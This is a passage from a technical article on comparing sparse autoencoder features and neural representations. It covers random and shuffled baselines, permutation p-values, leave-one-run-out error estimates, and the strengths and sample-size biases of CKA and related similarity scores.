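| Baseline | A score above it rules out | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | luck in a search over many directions | both dictionaries crowding into the directions where activations vary most |
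| Random directions with the data's covariance | that crowding | shared habits of the SAE training method |
| Shuffled inputs | coincidences between firing patterns in a finite sample | both features following something simple, such as a single token |
| SAEs trained on an untrained network | agreement that the text and the architecture produce by themselves | SAE artefacts that appear only on trained activations |

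Activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others. If $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, random directions drawn from it have cosines with an average square of about

$$\frac{\text{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{(\text{tr}\,\Sigma)^2}$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. This equals $1/d$ when the variance is the same in every direction and is larger otherwise. If it were $1/100$ for a 768-dimensional model, the chance level for 16,384 features would be roughly 0.44 instead of 0.16. To build this baseline, one can follow a recipe from Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They estimated the covariance from 100,000 tokens, drew vectors from a normal distribution with that covariance and scaled them to length one.

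Korznikov and colleagues used random directions to test measures of SAE quality. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder at random directions and trained the rest of the SAE, using Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. They chose the single feature that best separated texts by properties such as language, sentiment or the profession of the person described. With 225 features active, the SAE with the fixed decoder reached an average accuracy of 0.70, the same as a fully trained one. They attribute such results to dictionary size, because among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with a concept by chance.

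Two frozen SAEs with different random decoders would also make a useful baseline for agreement. Their directions agree only at chance level because the decoders are random. Any further agreement between their firing patterns, or between descriptions of their features, would show how much agreement comes from fitting both SAEs to the same activations.

Shuffling breaks the link between the two models' inputs, so token 1 in one table of activations no longer lines up with token 1 in the other. It has no effect on decoder cosines, which don't depend on a sample of inputs. A shuffled baseline can also be too easy to beat. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (*PHYSSAE*, 2026) looked for physical quantities in networks that solve differential equations. These quantities vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling the points destroys that smoothness, and every quantity they tried easily beat the shuffled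 baseline.

They instead compared each network with 20 others, five untrained and 15 trained on different equations. A linear readout of a network trained on the Burgers equation, a model of shock waves in fluids, recovered the diffusion term with an $R^2$ (share of variance explained) of 0.66. For 95% of the comparison networks, the $R^2$ was below 0.08. This is much better evidence that training on the equation produced the structure.

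Text has a similar problem, because a feature for legal language may fire throughout one document and nowhere in the next. Shuffling individual tokens breaks up these runs and makes chance correlations look smaller than they are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) notes that grouped samples need restricted shuffles that preserve the dependence between them. For text, this could mean cutting documents to equal length and shuffling them whole.

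If two SAEs trained on the same untrained network agree well, the agreement is real, but it can't be evidence of anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature and then used it to judge where the feature fired. In the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained models.

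The random copies had simpler features, which tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while the trained models' features became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Single-token features also match most easily between models, as the comparison of Pythia and Mamba showed. An untrained baseline therefore matters most for claims that two models share features.

Heap and colleagues tried three untrained versions of Pythia: its saved starting weights, random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and random weights with the trained embeddings left in place. The versions matched to the trained weights behaved more like the trained model than the saved starting weights did, possibly because the size of the weights affects how activations grow from layer to layer. This makes them the harder baseline to beat. Keeping the trained embeddings limits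 the comparison to what the later layers learned.

Vision research suggests that a single baseline isn't enough. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) measured how widely vision models share the dimensions of their representations, and repeated the analysis with Gaussian noise, image pixels and untrained versions of 79 architectures. Models that shared more dimensions better predicted activity in a visual area of the brain when they were trained ($r = 0.74$), but not when they were untrained ($r = 0.06$). Among the untrained models, sharing still predicted accuracy on an odd-one-out task ($r = 0.67$), so that correlation doesn't require learning.

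### From a baseline to a p-value

A single random baseline gives one number, while many of them show how often chance alone would reach the observed score. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs $K$ times, recompute the score $s^{(k)}$ each time and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : s^{(k)} \geq s_{\text{obs}}\}}{K + 1}$$

where $\#$ counts the shuffles that score at least as high as the real pairing. If 3 of 199 shuffles do so, $p = 4/200 = 0.02$. The added 1 counts the real pairing as one of the possible arrangements, which stops $p$ from ever being zero. With 199 shuffles it can't go below 0.005.

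Each shuffle has to repeat the whole analysis, including the search for partners and any filters. Reusing the partners found with the real data would compare the best of many pairs with an ordinary pair, and almost any match would appear to beat chance. Gröger and colleagues demonstrate this problem in searches for the most similar pair of layers, mostly using whole-representation scores such as CKA, which are themselves inflated by chance. Scores were still inflated when they corrected each layer pair separately and then took the maximum, but not when they corrected the maximum itself.

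A small p-value shows that the agreement is unlikely to be luck, but it says nothing about how strong the agreement is. For that, one can rescale the score so that chance becomes 0 and perfect agreement stays at 1:

$$s' = \frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

where $c$ is the average score of the baseline. The standard SAEs' 0.63 in the toy case becomes $0.03/0.4 = 0.08$, while the TopK score of 0.97 becomes 0.93. For Song and colleagues' mean cosine of 0.80 on real activations, chance is only about 0.14 and the rescaled score is 0.77, so correcting for random directions changes little.

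Rescaled scores are easier to compare across studies than multiples of the random level, because the highest possible multiple depends on the random level. Liu's score of 0.73 was 2.44 times the random level, so the random level was 0.30. Perfect agreement would have been only 3.3 times that level, but it would be 6.7 times a random level of 0.15. On a scale where the random level is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, Liu's score is 0.61.

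Gröger and colleagues use a more cautious version. They replace $c$ with a cut-off, the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, and set negative results to zero. With a cut-off of 0.10, an observed 0.30 becomes $0.20/0.90 = 0.22$. A zero on this scale means the score did not exceed the cut-off, which can happen because the sample was small. The choice of baseline matters more than the choice between the two versions, because a score rescaled against random directions can still come entirely from the data's covariance.

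### Resample runs, not pairs or features

An agreement score also needs a margin of error. Paulo and Belrose's 42% came from dictionaries of 32,768 features, so treating the features as independent trials would give a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. But all the features in an SAE come from one training run, and a new seed changes them together. The standard error therefore describes only how precisely the study measured this pair of SAEs and doesn't estimate how much the score might differ for another pair.

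Counting pairs of runs also overstates the sample size. Nine runs give $9 \times 8/2 = 36$ pairs, but each run appears in eight of them, so one unusual run can lower eight scores at once. When all the variation comes from differences between runs, treating the 36 scores as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. Venhoff and colleagues' match rate of 93.3% is an average over ten comparisons among only five runs.

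One remedy is to leave out each run in turn. Suppose four runs, A to D, have these agreement scores:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| B | | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| C | | | 0.58 |

The mean is 0.70. Leaving out a run means removing all three of its pairs:

| Run left out | Remaining scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82, 0.62, 0.58 | 0.673 |
| B | 0.78, 0.60, 0.58 | 0.653 |
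| C | 0.80, 0.60, 0.62 | 0.673 |
| D | 0.80, 0.78, 0.82 | 0.800 |

With $N$ runs, mean score $\bar s$ and $s_{(-i)}$ for the mean without run $i$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N}\sum_i \left(s_{(-i)} - \bar s\right)^2} = \sqrt{\frac{3}{4} \times 0.0136} \approx 0.10$$

Treating the six scores as independent would give an uncertainty of 0.045, less than half as much. The second table also shows that the uncertainty comes from D, which agrees less with A, B and C than they do with each other (about 0.80). Four runs are too few to tell whether D is a rare outcome or one of many solutions that training can reach.

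The bootstrap also works. It repeatedly draws runs at random with replacement and recomputes the mean each time. The same run can appear twice in a draw, and its agreement with its own copy is 1, so these pairs inflate the result unless they are dropped.

For a single feature, the other runs do count as separate trials. With the 95 comparison runs of Gerasimov and colleagues, a reappearance rate of 75% has a standard error of about 4 points; with eight runs, it would be about 15 points. A feature missing from all eight could still have a reappearance probability of up to 31% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval), compared with 3% for one missing from all 95. Eight runs are therefore enough to show that many features seldom recur, but not to show that a particular feature never will.

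### Comparing two training methods

The number of runs also limits any claim that one method is more consistent than another. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAE variants by treating each training run as one data point. They trained each variant 13 times, pooled the 26 results for two variants, dealt them at random into two groups and counted how often the difference between the groups was as large as the real one. With $n$ runs per method, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is

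$$\frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

With three runs per method, the smallest possible p-value from a two-sided permutation test is $2/20 = 0.1$, so the test cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold, however large the difference. With four runs per method, it can reach 0.029.

Baker and Li's measures, such as explained variance, give one number per run, whereas an agreement score describes a pair of runs. A simple solution is to use each run in only one pair, so that eight runs of a method give four independent scores, enough for the test to reach a p-value of 0.029. The test then leaves out the other 24 pairs, but they can still be used to estimate the average score.

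A difference can be highly statistically significant and still small, so a significance test doesn't show whether the difference matters. In one of Baker and Li's comparisons, the two groups' average explained variances were 0.828 and 0.846. No random regrouping produced a gap as large as 0.018, because explained variance hardly changed from seed to seed.

Some of the noise may come from the evaluation or from the SAE itself. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin re-ran the metrics of SAEBench, a widely used test suite, on an unchanged SAE with new random seeds and found more variation than researchers had assumed. Agreement measures that rely on sampled texts or model-written descriptions could have the same problem, which can be checked by repeating the evaluation on the same pair of SAEs. Baker and Li's variational SAEs are an extreme case of noise inside the SAE, because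 they add random noise before choosing which 256 of 2,048 features to activate. When Baker and Li passed the same token through one trained SAE twice, the two sets of active features had an overlap (shared features divided by all features active in either pass) of about 0.11, barely above the 0.067 expected by chance. Low overlap between the active features of two such SAEs would therefore be weak evidence that their dictionaries differ, since two passes through the same SAE also overlap very little.

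## What CKA and related scores measure, and what they cannot see

Some scores compare two whole representations without matching any features. The best known, centered kernel alignment (CKA), measures how similarly two representations arrange the same inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is quick to calculate and can compare models of different sizes. But two sets of features can have a CKA of 1 even if none of their features match, and the score can be close to 0 for sets with the same content.

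### How CKA works

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought CKA into the study of neural networks. The calculation starts with the activations of both models on the same inputs. Suppose model A has two-dimensional activations, model B has one-dimensional ones, and there are three texts:

| Text | A | B | A, centred | B, centred |
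|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | 5 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 4 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 3 | (−1, −1) | −1 |

Centring subtracts each column's average. Call the centred tables $X$ and $Y$, with one row per text. The next step is to take the dot product of every pair of texts within each model, which gives two tables of the same size even though the models have different numbers of dimensions:

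$$K = XX^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1\\ 0 & 1 & -1\\ -1 & -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = YY^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1\\ 0 & 0 & 0\\ -1 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Linear CKA is the cosine between these two tables, with each treated as one long list of nine numbers:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F} = \frac{5}{\sqrt{10}\times 2} = 0.79$$

Without centring the result would be 0.95, because the average activation would dominate both tables.

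Kornblith and colleagues point out that the same number comes from comparing columns instead of rows:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Up to a constant factor, the numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between every column of $X$ and every column of $Y$. It doesn't require individual columns to correspond, and many weak relationships can contribute as much as one strong one.

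CKA gives far more weight to high-variance directions because its formula squares the variances. Suppose two models share one direction with a variance of 10, and each also has 20 directions with a variance of 1 that are unrelated to anything in the other. The shared direction holds a third of the variance in each model, but CKA is $10^2/(10^2 + 20) = 0.83$. Kornblith and colleagues found this kind of concentration in image classifiers. In a 64-dimensional layer near the output, two networks trained from different seeds shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes they had learned to distinguish.

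### Why CKA replaced CCA

The earlier standard was canonical correlation analysis (CCA). It finds a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats this with new sums uncorrelated with the previous ones, and the score is the average of these correlations. SVCCA, the version that Lan and colleagues used, first discards the directions with the least variance.

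CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear map, including one that stretches some directions and shrinks others. Kornblith and colleagues proved that this invariance makes CCA useless when a representation has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs. In that case, a linear map can turn any set of linearly independent points into any other, so every such representation gets the same score.

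They also tested the measures on ten image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. For each layer of one network, the most similar layer of another should be the one at the same depth. CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time. Depending on how the correlations were averaged, CCA was right 1.4% or 10.6% of the time, and SVCCA 9.9% or 15.1%. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. However, all the measures passed a similar test on transformers, where a version of CCA was among the best.

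### Related scores and what each one ignores

Most disagreement about these scores is over which differences they should ignore, as *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) notes. Three other common scores also compare how two models arrange the same inputs:

- **Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each model and calculates the rank correlation of the two lists. It is high when both models agree on which pairs are closest and which are furthest apart.
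- **Procrustes distance** is what remains of the difference between $X$ and $Y$ after the best rotation. Researchers usually centre both tables and scale them to the same total size first.
- **Mutual nearest neighbours** finds each input's $k$ closest inputs in both models and calculates how many the two lists share. If six of ten neighbours are the same, that input scores 0.6.

Reordering the dimensions or changing the overall scale does not affect any of these scores, but they differ in which other changes affect them. The last row is for a score that matches individual features, described below.

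| Score | Unchanged by rotation? | Unchanged by rescaling features separately? | Unchanged by any invertible linear map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | only if it keeps the same directions | only if it keeps the same directions |
| Linear CKA | yes | no | no |
| RSA with Euclidean distance | yes | no | no |
| Procrustes distance | yes | no | no |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | yes | no | no |
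| Soft matching correlation | no | yes, if the factors are positive | no |

The entry for RSA depends on the distance measure, as the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains. Correlation distance, a common choice, can change slightly under rotation because it subtracts the average of each activation vector's components.

The choice between these scores can change a study's conclusion. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the idea that better models converge on similar representations. Bangachev and colleagues note that the work behind it found a clear trend toward convergence with nearest neighbours but only a very weak one with CKA. Two models can place the same inputs close together but differ in how far apart they place the distant ones.

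### A CKA of 1 with no matching features

CKA ignores rotations, but a claim about features is a claim about particular directions. Suppose the columns of $X$ record four independent features with equal variance, and a second decomposition describes the same inputs with $Y = XQ$, where

$$Q = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1\\ 1&1&-1&-1\\ 1&-1&1&-1\\ 1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This is a scaled Hadamard matrix, and its columns are the four mixed directions from the subspace example near the start. Because $QQ^\top$ is the identity matrix,

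$$YY^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$$

The two tables of dot products are identical, so CKA is exactly 1. But as in the subspace example, every cosine has an absolute value of only 0.5, and no features match. The correlations between the features' values are just as low.

No rotation in four dimensions could produce worse matches, because the squared entries in each row of a rotation matrix add up to 1, so at least one of the four entries must have an absolute value of 0.5 or more. CKA is at its maximum here even though the best cosines are as low as they can be.

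*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) gives a visual example. The first layer of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, contains filters that detect edges. After a random rotation, hardly any of the filters look like edge detectors, but CKA, CCA and Procrustes distance treat the original and rotated versions as equivalent.

Ignoring rotation is appropriate when comparing the raw activations of separately trained transformers, because their coordinates are largely arbitrary. It becomes a problem when testing whether two SAEs learned the same directions.

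Strong overall agreement might force individual features to agree. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a result of this kind for neurons in *Contravariance Theory*. If two networks agree up to a linear map at two successive layers, and the task uses each neuron's nonlinearity, their neurons must match one to one. They also prove that two representations with a CKA close to 1 are close to rotated copies of each other.

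However, the second guarantee is loose at ordinary scores. If both representations have the same number of dimensions and spread their variance evenly, the best rotation and overall rescaling leave at most $2\sqrt{1-\text{CKA}}$ of the variance unexplained. This limit is 20% for a CKA of 0.99 and 63% for 0.9. The bound is weaker when a few directions dominate the variance. The result about neurons assumes networks without redundant units, but SAE dictionaries can contain hundreds of duplicates. So neither theorem makes a high CKA evidence that two dictionaries match.

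### What to put into CKA

A statement such as "the two SAEs had a CKA of 0.95" is incomplete, because there are at least four things one could compare.

| CKA calculated on | Rows of the tables | Result for two SAEs trained on the same layer |
|---|---|---|
| raw activations | inputs | exactly 1, before training either SAE |
| reconstructions | inputs | close to 1 if both SAEs are accurate |
| feature activations | inputs | depends mostly on strong and frequent features |
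| decoder weights | features | depends on how one pairs the features |

CKA on raw activations is useful for comparing two models, but not for comparing two SAEs on the same layer. Raw activations contain no information about the SAEs, so CKA would compare the same activations with themselves.

Reconstructions do come from the SAEs, but they mainly show that both SAEs work. Write them as $X + E_1$ and $X + E_2$, where $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the errors. With no errors, both tables of dot products would be $XX^\top$ and CKA would be 1, whatever features produced the reconstructions. For small errors, an inequality in Yamins and Nayebi's proof is enough. If the two tables differ by a fraction $\delta$ of the smaller table's size, then

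$$\text{CKA} \geq 1 - 2\delta^2$$

A difference of 10% therefore still guarantees a CKA of at least 0.98.

For less accurate SAEs, a simple model gives a rough estimate of CKA. It assumes that all directions have equal variance and that each reconstruction is a slightly shrunken copy of the activations plus independent noise. If both SAEs explain a share $v$ of the variance, CKA is then $v^2$. The eight SAEs that Li trained explained about 89% of the variance, so the estimate is 0.79, although pairs of them shared only about a fifth of their features at a cosine of 0.9.

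The true figure is probably higher, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose one direction accounts for half the variance and the rest is spread evenly over 100 others. If the SAEs explain 99% of the variance in that direction and 81% of the rest, total explained variance is 90% and CKA is 0.98. Errors shared by both SAEs raise CKA further. None of these calculations depends on which features are in the dictionaries, so presenting a high score on reconstructions as agreement between features would be a false replication.

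Feature activations are a more sensible input, since a feature that fires on different tokens changes the table. But CKA gives rare features almost no weight. For example, two dictionaries might each have 10 features that fire on 10% of tokens and 1,000 that fire on 0.1%, all independently and with the same strength. If the 10 common features match perfectly and the 1,000 rare ones are unrelated, only 1% of the features match, and these account for half of all firings. CKA is still 0.99, because it squares each feature's variance. A feature that fires with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so each common feature counts about 8,000 times as much as a rare one.

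SAE activations also can't be negative, so they all lie in the same corner of the space. Bangachev and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer comparing nearest neighbours over using scores such as CKA for sparse codes. They also paired features one to one and added up how strongly the paired features fire together. The total was thousands of standard deviations above what the same calculation gave with the inputs shuffled. This rules out chance, but a few common features could still account for most of the agreement.

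Decoder weights have no inputs to use as rows, so Lan and colleagues used their paired features instead. Their tests by topic show why SVCCA has to discard directions. The emotion group had only 24 pairs of features, in spaces of 512 and 768 dimensions. With so few pairs, plain CCA would normally score 1 however the features were paired, by the argument Kornblith and colleagues used. SVCCA averaged 0.15 on shuffled pairs, so it had discarded enough directions to avoid this.

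When both SAEs come from the same model, one could skip the pairing by making the model's dimensions the rows and the features the columns. This is a trap. Two random dictionaries of $F$ features in $d$ dimensions both cover the space almost evenly, so their tables are nearly the same, and CKA is about

$$\frac{F}{F+d}$$

For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, that gives a chance level of 0.96.

### Rescaled and duplicated features

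CKA can also score two networks as dissimilar when they compute the same function from the same features. Yamins and Nayebi construct an example with two features, $g_1$ and $g_2$, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Network A has $M$ copies of $g_1$ and one of $g_2$, while Network B has one copy of $g_1$ and $M$ of $g_2$. Each network divides a feature's effect on the next layer among that feature's copies, so the outputs are identical.

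Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the tables of dot products that the two features would produce on their own. Network A's table is $Mq_1 + q_2$ and network B's is $q_1 + Mq_2$. The cosine between them is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{2M}{M^2+1}$$

| Copies ($M$) | CKA |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.20 |

With enough copies, CKA gets as close to zero as one likes, although a linear map turns either representation into the other exactly.

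Tripling a feature's strength multiplies its variance by nine, which has the same effect on the table as nine copies of the feature. If A triples $g_1$ and B triples $g_2$, CKA falls to 0.22, even if the next layer's weights compensate exactly. Most SAEs limit such rescaling by fixing the length of their decoder vectors, but nothing prevents duplicates.

Dividing each feature's activations by their standard deviation before calculating CKA removes differences in scale. It also gives a feature that fired twice in the sample as much weight as one that fired thousands of times, so it makes sense to drop the rarest features first. Correcting for duplicate features is harder. Yamins and Nayebi define a corrected CKA in which each distinct feature counts once, regardless of its strength or number of copies. Calculating it requires first deciding which features are the same, and CKA was attractive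 mainly because it avoided that decision.

### Scores that depend on the axes

A score for features should ignore their order but not their rotation. One-to-one matching of firing patterns does this, but it leaves features unmatched when the dictionaries have different widths. Khosla and Williams generalise it by letting features split their matches. In a comparison of $N_x$ features with $N_y$ features, each feature on the first side has a weight of $1/N_x$ to distribute and each on the second side can receive $1/N_y$. The soft matching score is the highest total correlation that any such distribution can achieve:

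$$s = \max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, r_{ij}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the weight that feature $i$ sends to feature $j$, and $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between their activations. With equal widths, this is the mean correlation over the best one-to-one matching, much like PW-MCC but with firing patterns instead of directions and without the absolute value.

Suppose one dictionary contains two uncorrelated features, $a$ and $b$, and the other contains $a$, a copy of $a$, and $b$. Each feature in the first dictionary has a weight of 1/2, and each in the second can receive 1/3. Of the weight on $a$, 1/3 goes to its counterpart and the remaining 1/6 to the copy. Of the weight on $b$, 1/3 goes to its counterpart, but the remaining 1/6 has to go to the copy of $a$, which has zero correlation with $b$. The score is 5/6, or about 0.83.

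Nearest-neighbour matching from the first dictionary would give 1 here, but it can make a wide enough dictionary look similar to any other. Khosla and Williams describe networks $X$ and $Y$, with three neurons each and nothing in common, and a six-neuron network $Z$ that contains all the neurons of both. The nearest-neighbour score is 1 between $X$ and $Z$, 1 between $Y$ and $Z$, and 0 between $X$ and $Y$. Soft matching gives $Z$ a score of 0.5 with each of the others.

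Soft matching doesn't solve the problem of duplicates. In Yamins and Nayebi's example with ten copies, only two of the eleven features in each network can have a proper match, so the score is $2/11 = 0.18$, slightly below the CKA of 0.20. Nearest-neighbour matching would give 1. *Convergent Learning* (2015), an early study that matched neurons between image networks, found a mild version of the duplicate problem. If one network had six similar filters and the other had five, one-to-one matching paired the sixth with an almost unrelated filter.

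Khosla and Williams also used soft matching to test whether the axes of a representation matter. They took two image networks trained from different seeds and gradually rotated the activations of one, recalculating the score at each step. CKA would have stayed the same throughout, but the soft matching score fell steadily, so the two networks' neurons had been more alike than the arrangement of inputs alone required. The result also held for networks with different architectures or different training images.

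The same experiment would make a good baseline for SAEs. Randomly rotating one SAE's decoder directions preserves the angles between them, so any drop in the matched cosine must come from the particular directions the two SAEs learned. A full random rotation also moves features out of the directions where activations vary most, which alone could lower the score. Rotating only among directions with similar variance would avoid most of this effect.

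When networks use superposition, an axis-sensitive score computed on neurons instead of features can be low even if the networks represent the same features. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculate that if one network gives each feature its own neuron and the other mixes $n$ features equally in each neuron, the best correlations fall to $1/\sqrt n$. This is 0.58 for three features and 0.5 for four, the same value as in the Hadamard example.

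Longon and colleagues then trained pairs of small networks to represent up to 64 known features with 8, 16 or 32 neurons. They compared neurons by how they mixed the features that both networks represented, and almost every neuron's best match scored below 0.5. Replacing the neurons with SAE features raised the soft matching score sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for those with 8, possibly because the two networks had learned to represent different features. Even with 32 neurons, where both networks represented nearly all 64 features, the score stayed below 1. Longon and colleagues suggest that SAE errors may be part of the reason, so soft matching on SAE features can still understate how much two networks share.

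### When CKA is useful

CKA is most useful before anyone compares features. To compare two models of different depths, a researcher must choose which layers to pair, and CKA on raw activations gives a reasonable starting point without training any SAEs. It can also reveal layers that do little. Kornblith and colleagues made an image network eight times as deep as the original and found that more than half of its layers closely resembled the last one. Simple classifiers trained on each layer confirmed this, as their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

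CKA can also help explain a low match rate between two models. If the raw activations have a low CKA, the models themselves differ, and better SAEs may not find many more matches. If CKA is high but few features match, the two SAEs may have divided similar activations along different axes. Bhalla and colleagues found a similar contrast between SAEs of different types. Soft matching showed no clear agreement between their features, but the features taken together gave highly consistent coordinates along curved concepts. The soft matching result matters for transferring a particular feature, and the coordinate result matters for studying the shape of a concept.

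CKA can also check results from methods that fit a map between two representations, because it has no fitted parameters that could overfit. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) uses RSA and a debiased version of CKA to recheck its comparisons of models with brain recordings. The debiased version matters because ordinary CKA is too high when there are few inputs relative to the number of dimensions.

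## How sample size, outliers and layer search distort CKA

Two independent tables of random numbers have a CKA of about 0.5 when there are as many inputs as dimensions. Outliers can raise or lower the score. Similarity between the inputs raises it, as does picking the best result from many pairs of layers.

### Too few inputs

Suppose two models' activations are independent of each other, with $n$ inputs, $d$ dimensions and random entries of mean 0 and variance 1. CKA compares the two tables of dot products, $K$ and $L$. Each diagonal entry is the dot product of an input with itself, which is about $d$ in both tables. Each entry off the diagonal is the dot product of two unrelated vectors, so it averages 0 and its square averages $d$. When we multiply the tables entry by entry and add up, the off-diagonal products cancel and the diagonal remains:

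$$\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij} \approx nd^2, \qquad \|K\|_F^2 \approx \|L\|_F^2 \approx nd^2 + n^2d$$

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

This is 0.5 when inputs equal dimensions, 0.09 with ten times as many inputs and 0.91 with a tenth as many. Every input resembles itself in both models, and with few inputs these uninformative entries carry much of the weight. (The chance level of 0.96 for decoder weights in the last section comes from the same formula, with the model's 768 dimensions in the role of the inputs.)

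Because real activations vary unevenly across directions, what matters is their effective dimension, where $\Sigma$ is again the covariance matrix:

$$\gamma = \frac{(\text{tr}\,\Sigma)^2}{\text{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

A 768-dimensional model with $\gamma = 100$ has a chance level of 0.09 with 1,000 inputs, instead of the 0.43 that $d/(n+d)$ would give. SAE codes can have a much higher chance level. If 16,384 features all fire equally often, $\gamma$ is 16,384 no matter how few are active at once, and it takes about 160,000 tokens to bring the chance level down to 0.09. Real dictionaries have a few very common features, which lowers $\gamma$ considerably.

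The bias also affects models that really are similar. If the true CKA is $c$ and both models have the same $\gamma$, the same calculation gives

$$\text{measured CKA} \approx \frac{\gamma + nc}{\gamma + n}$$

This is a weighted average of the true value and 1. With $n = \gamma$, a true CKA of 0.25 is measured as 0.625. Gröger and colleagues prove that the measured value goes to 1 as the models get wider, whatever the true similarity. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between image networks approached 1 as their layers got wider. This bias may explain some of that trend, because the layers grew while the test set stayed the same size.

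The derivation suggests the remedy, which is to leave out the diagonal. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the tables before centring, with zeros on the diagonal, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of ones. Unbiased CKA (also called debiased CKA) uses

$$H(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\text{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L) + \frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1}{n-2}\right]$$

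$$\text{unbiased CKA} = \frac{H(K,L)}{\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}}$$

The last two terms in the bracket do the centring. The result can be slightly negative when two representations are unrelated. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) calculates $H$ on small batches of inputs, so that the activations for the whole dataset don't have to fit in memory.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, tested ordinary and unbiased CKA on random numbers. They kept one table at 1,024 inputs by 1,024 dimensions and widened the other from 10 dimensions to 250,000. Unbiased CKA stayed near zero while ordinary CKA climbed. When the widths differ, the chance level of ordinary CKA is the geometric mean of $d/(n+d)$ for the two tables, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $d$ is the number of dimensions.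 Here it rises from 0.07 to 0.71.

They then compared two image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. For fMRI scans, ordinary CKA was only slightly higher with the recordings in the right order than with them shuffled. For MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields, there was no difference. Ordinary CKA even rose from layer to layer with shuffled recordings, which could easily be mistaken for a finding about the brain. Unbiased CKA was about zero for shuffled recordings and slightly positive for correctly ordered fMRI.

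It is easy to collect more inputs for language models, so a small sample is hard to justify. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA between image models stabilized at 10,000 images, but a variant that gives most weight to nearby inputs needed 30,000. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so 10,000 tokens from ten documents provide much less information than the same number from 10,000 documents.

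### Recording only some of the dimensions

Unbiased CKA corrects for missing inputs but not for missing dimensions. Neuroscientists record a small sample of the neurons in a brain region, and Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that this makes similar populations look different. If researchers record $Q$ neurons from each of two populations with effective dimension $\gamma$, unbiased CKA is on average about

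$$\frac{\text{true CKA}}{1+(\gamma-1)/Q}$$

With $\gamma = 300$ and 200 neurons sampled from each side, two identical populations have a measured CKA of 0.40. Chun and colleagues tested this in monkeys by comparing two separate sets of electrodes in the same brain region, where the true CKA should be 1. Both ordinary and unbiased CKA were well below 1 and depended on the number of electrodes. An estimator that corrects for both kinds of sampling stayed close to 1.

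Murphy and colleagues took the near-zero scores on random data as a sign that unbiased CKA no longer depends on the number of dimensions. Chun and colleagues reply that scores are independent of dimension only when the true CKA is zero. Their formula supports this, since it multiplies the true CKA by a constant factor that leaves zero unchanged and shrinks every other value.

Researchers who study artificial networks can normally record every dimension of an activation, so they don't need this correction. But the problem returns if they calculate CKA on a sample of SAE features to save memory. If they draw 1,000 features at random from each of two identical dictionaries of 16,384 equally common features, the samples share only about 61 features, and CKA is about 0.06. The correction can also overstate similarity when it isn't needed. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues with complete data,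 Chun and colleagues' estimator stayed near its maximum even though unbiased CKA was far lower.

### High-variance directions

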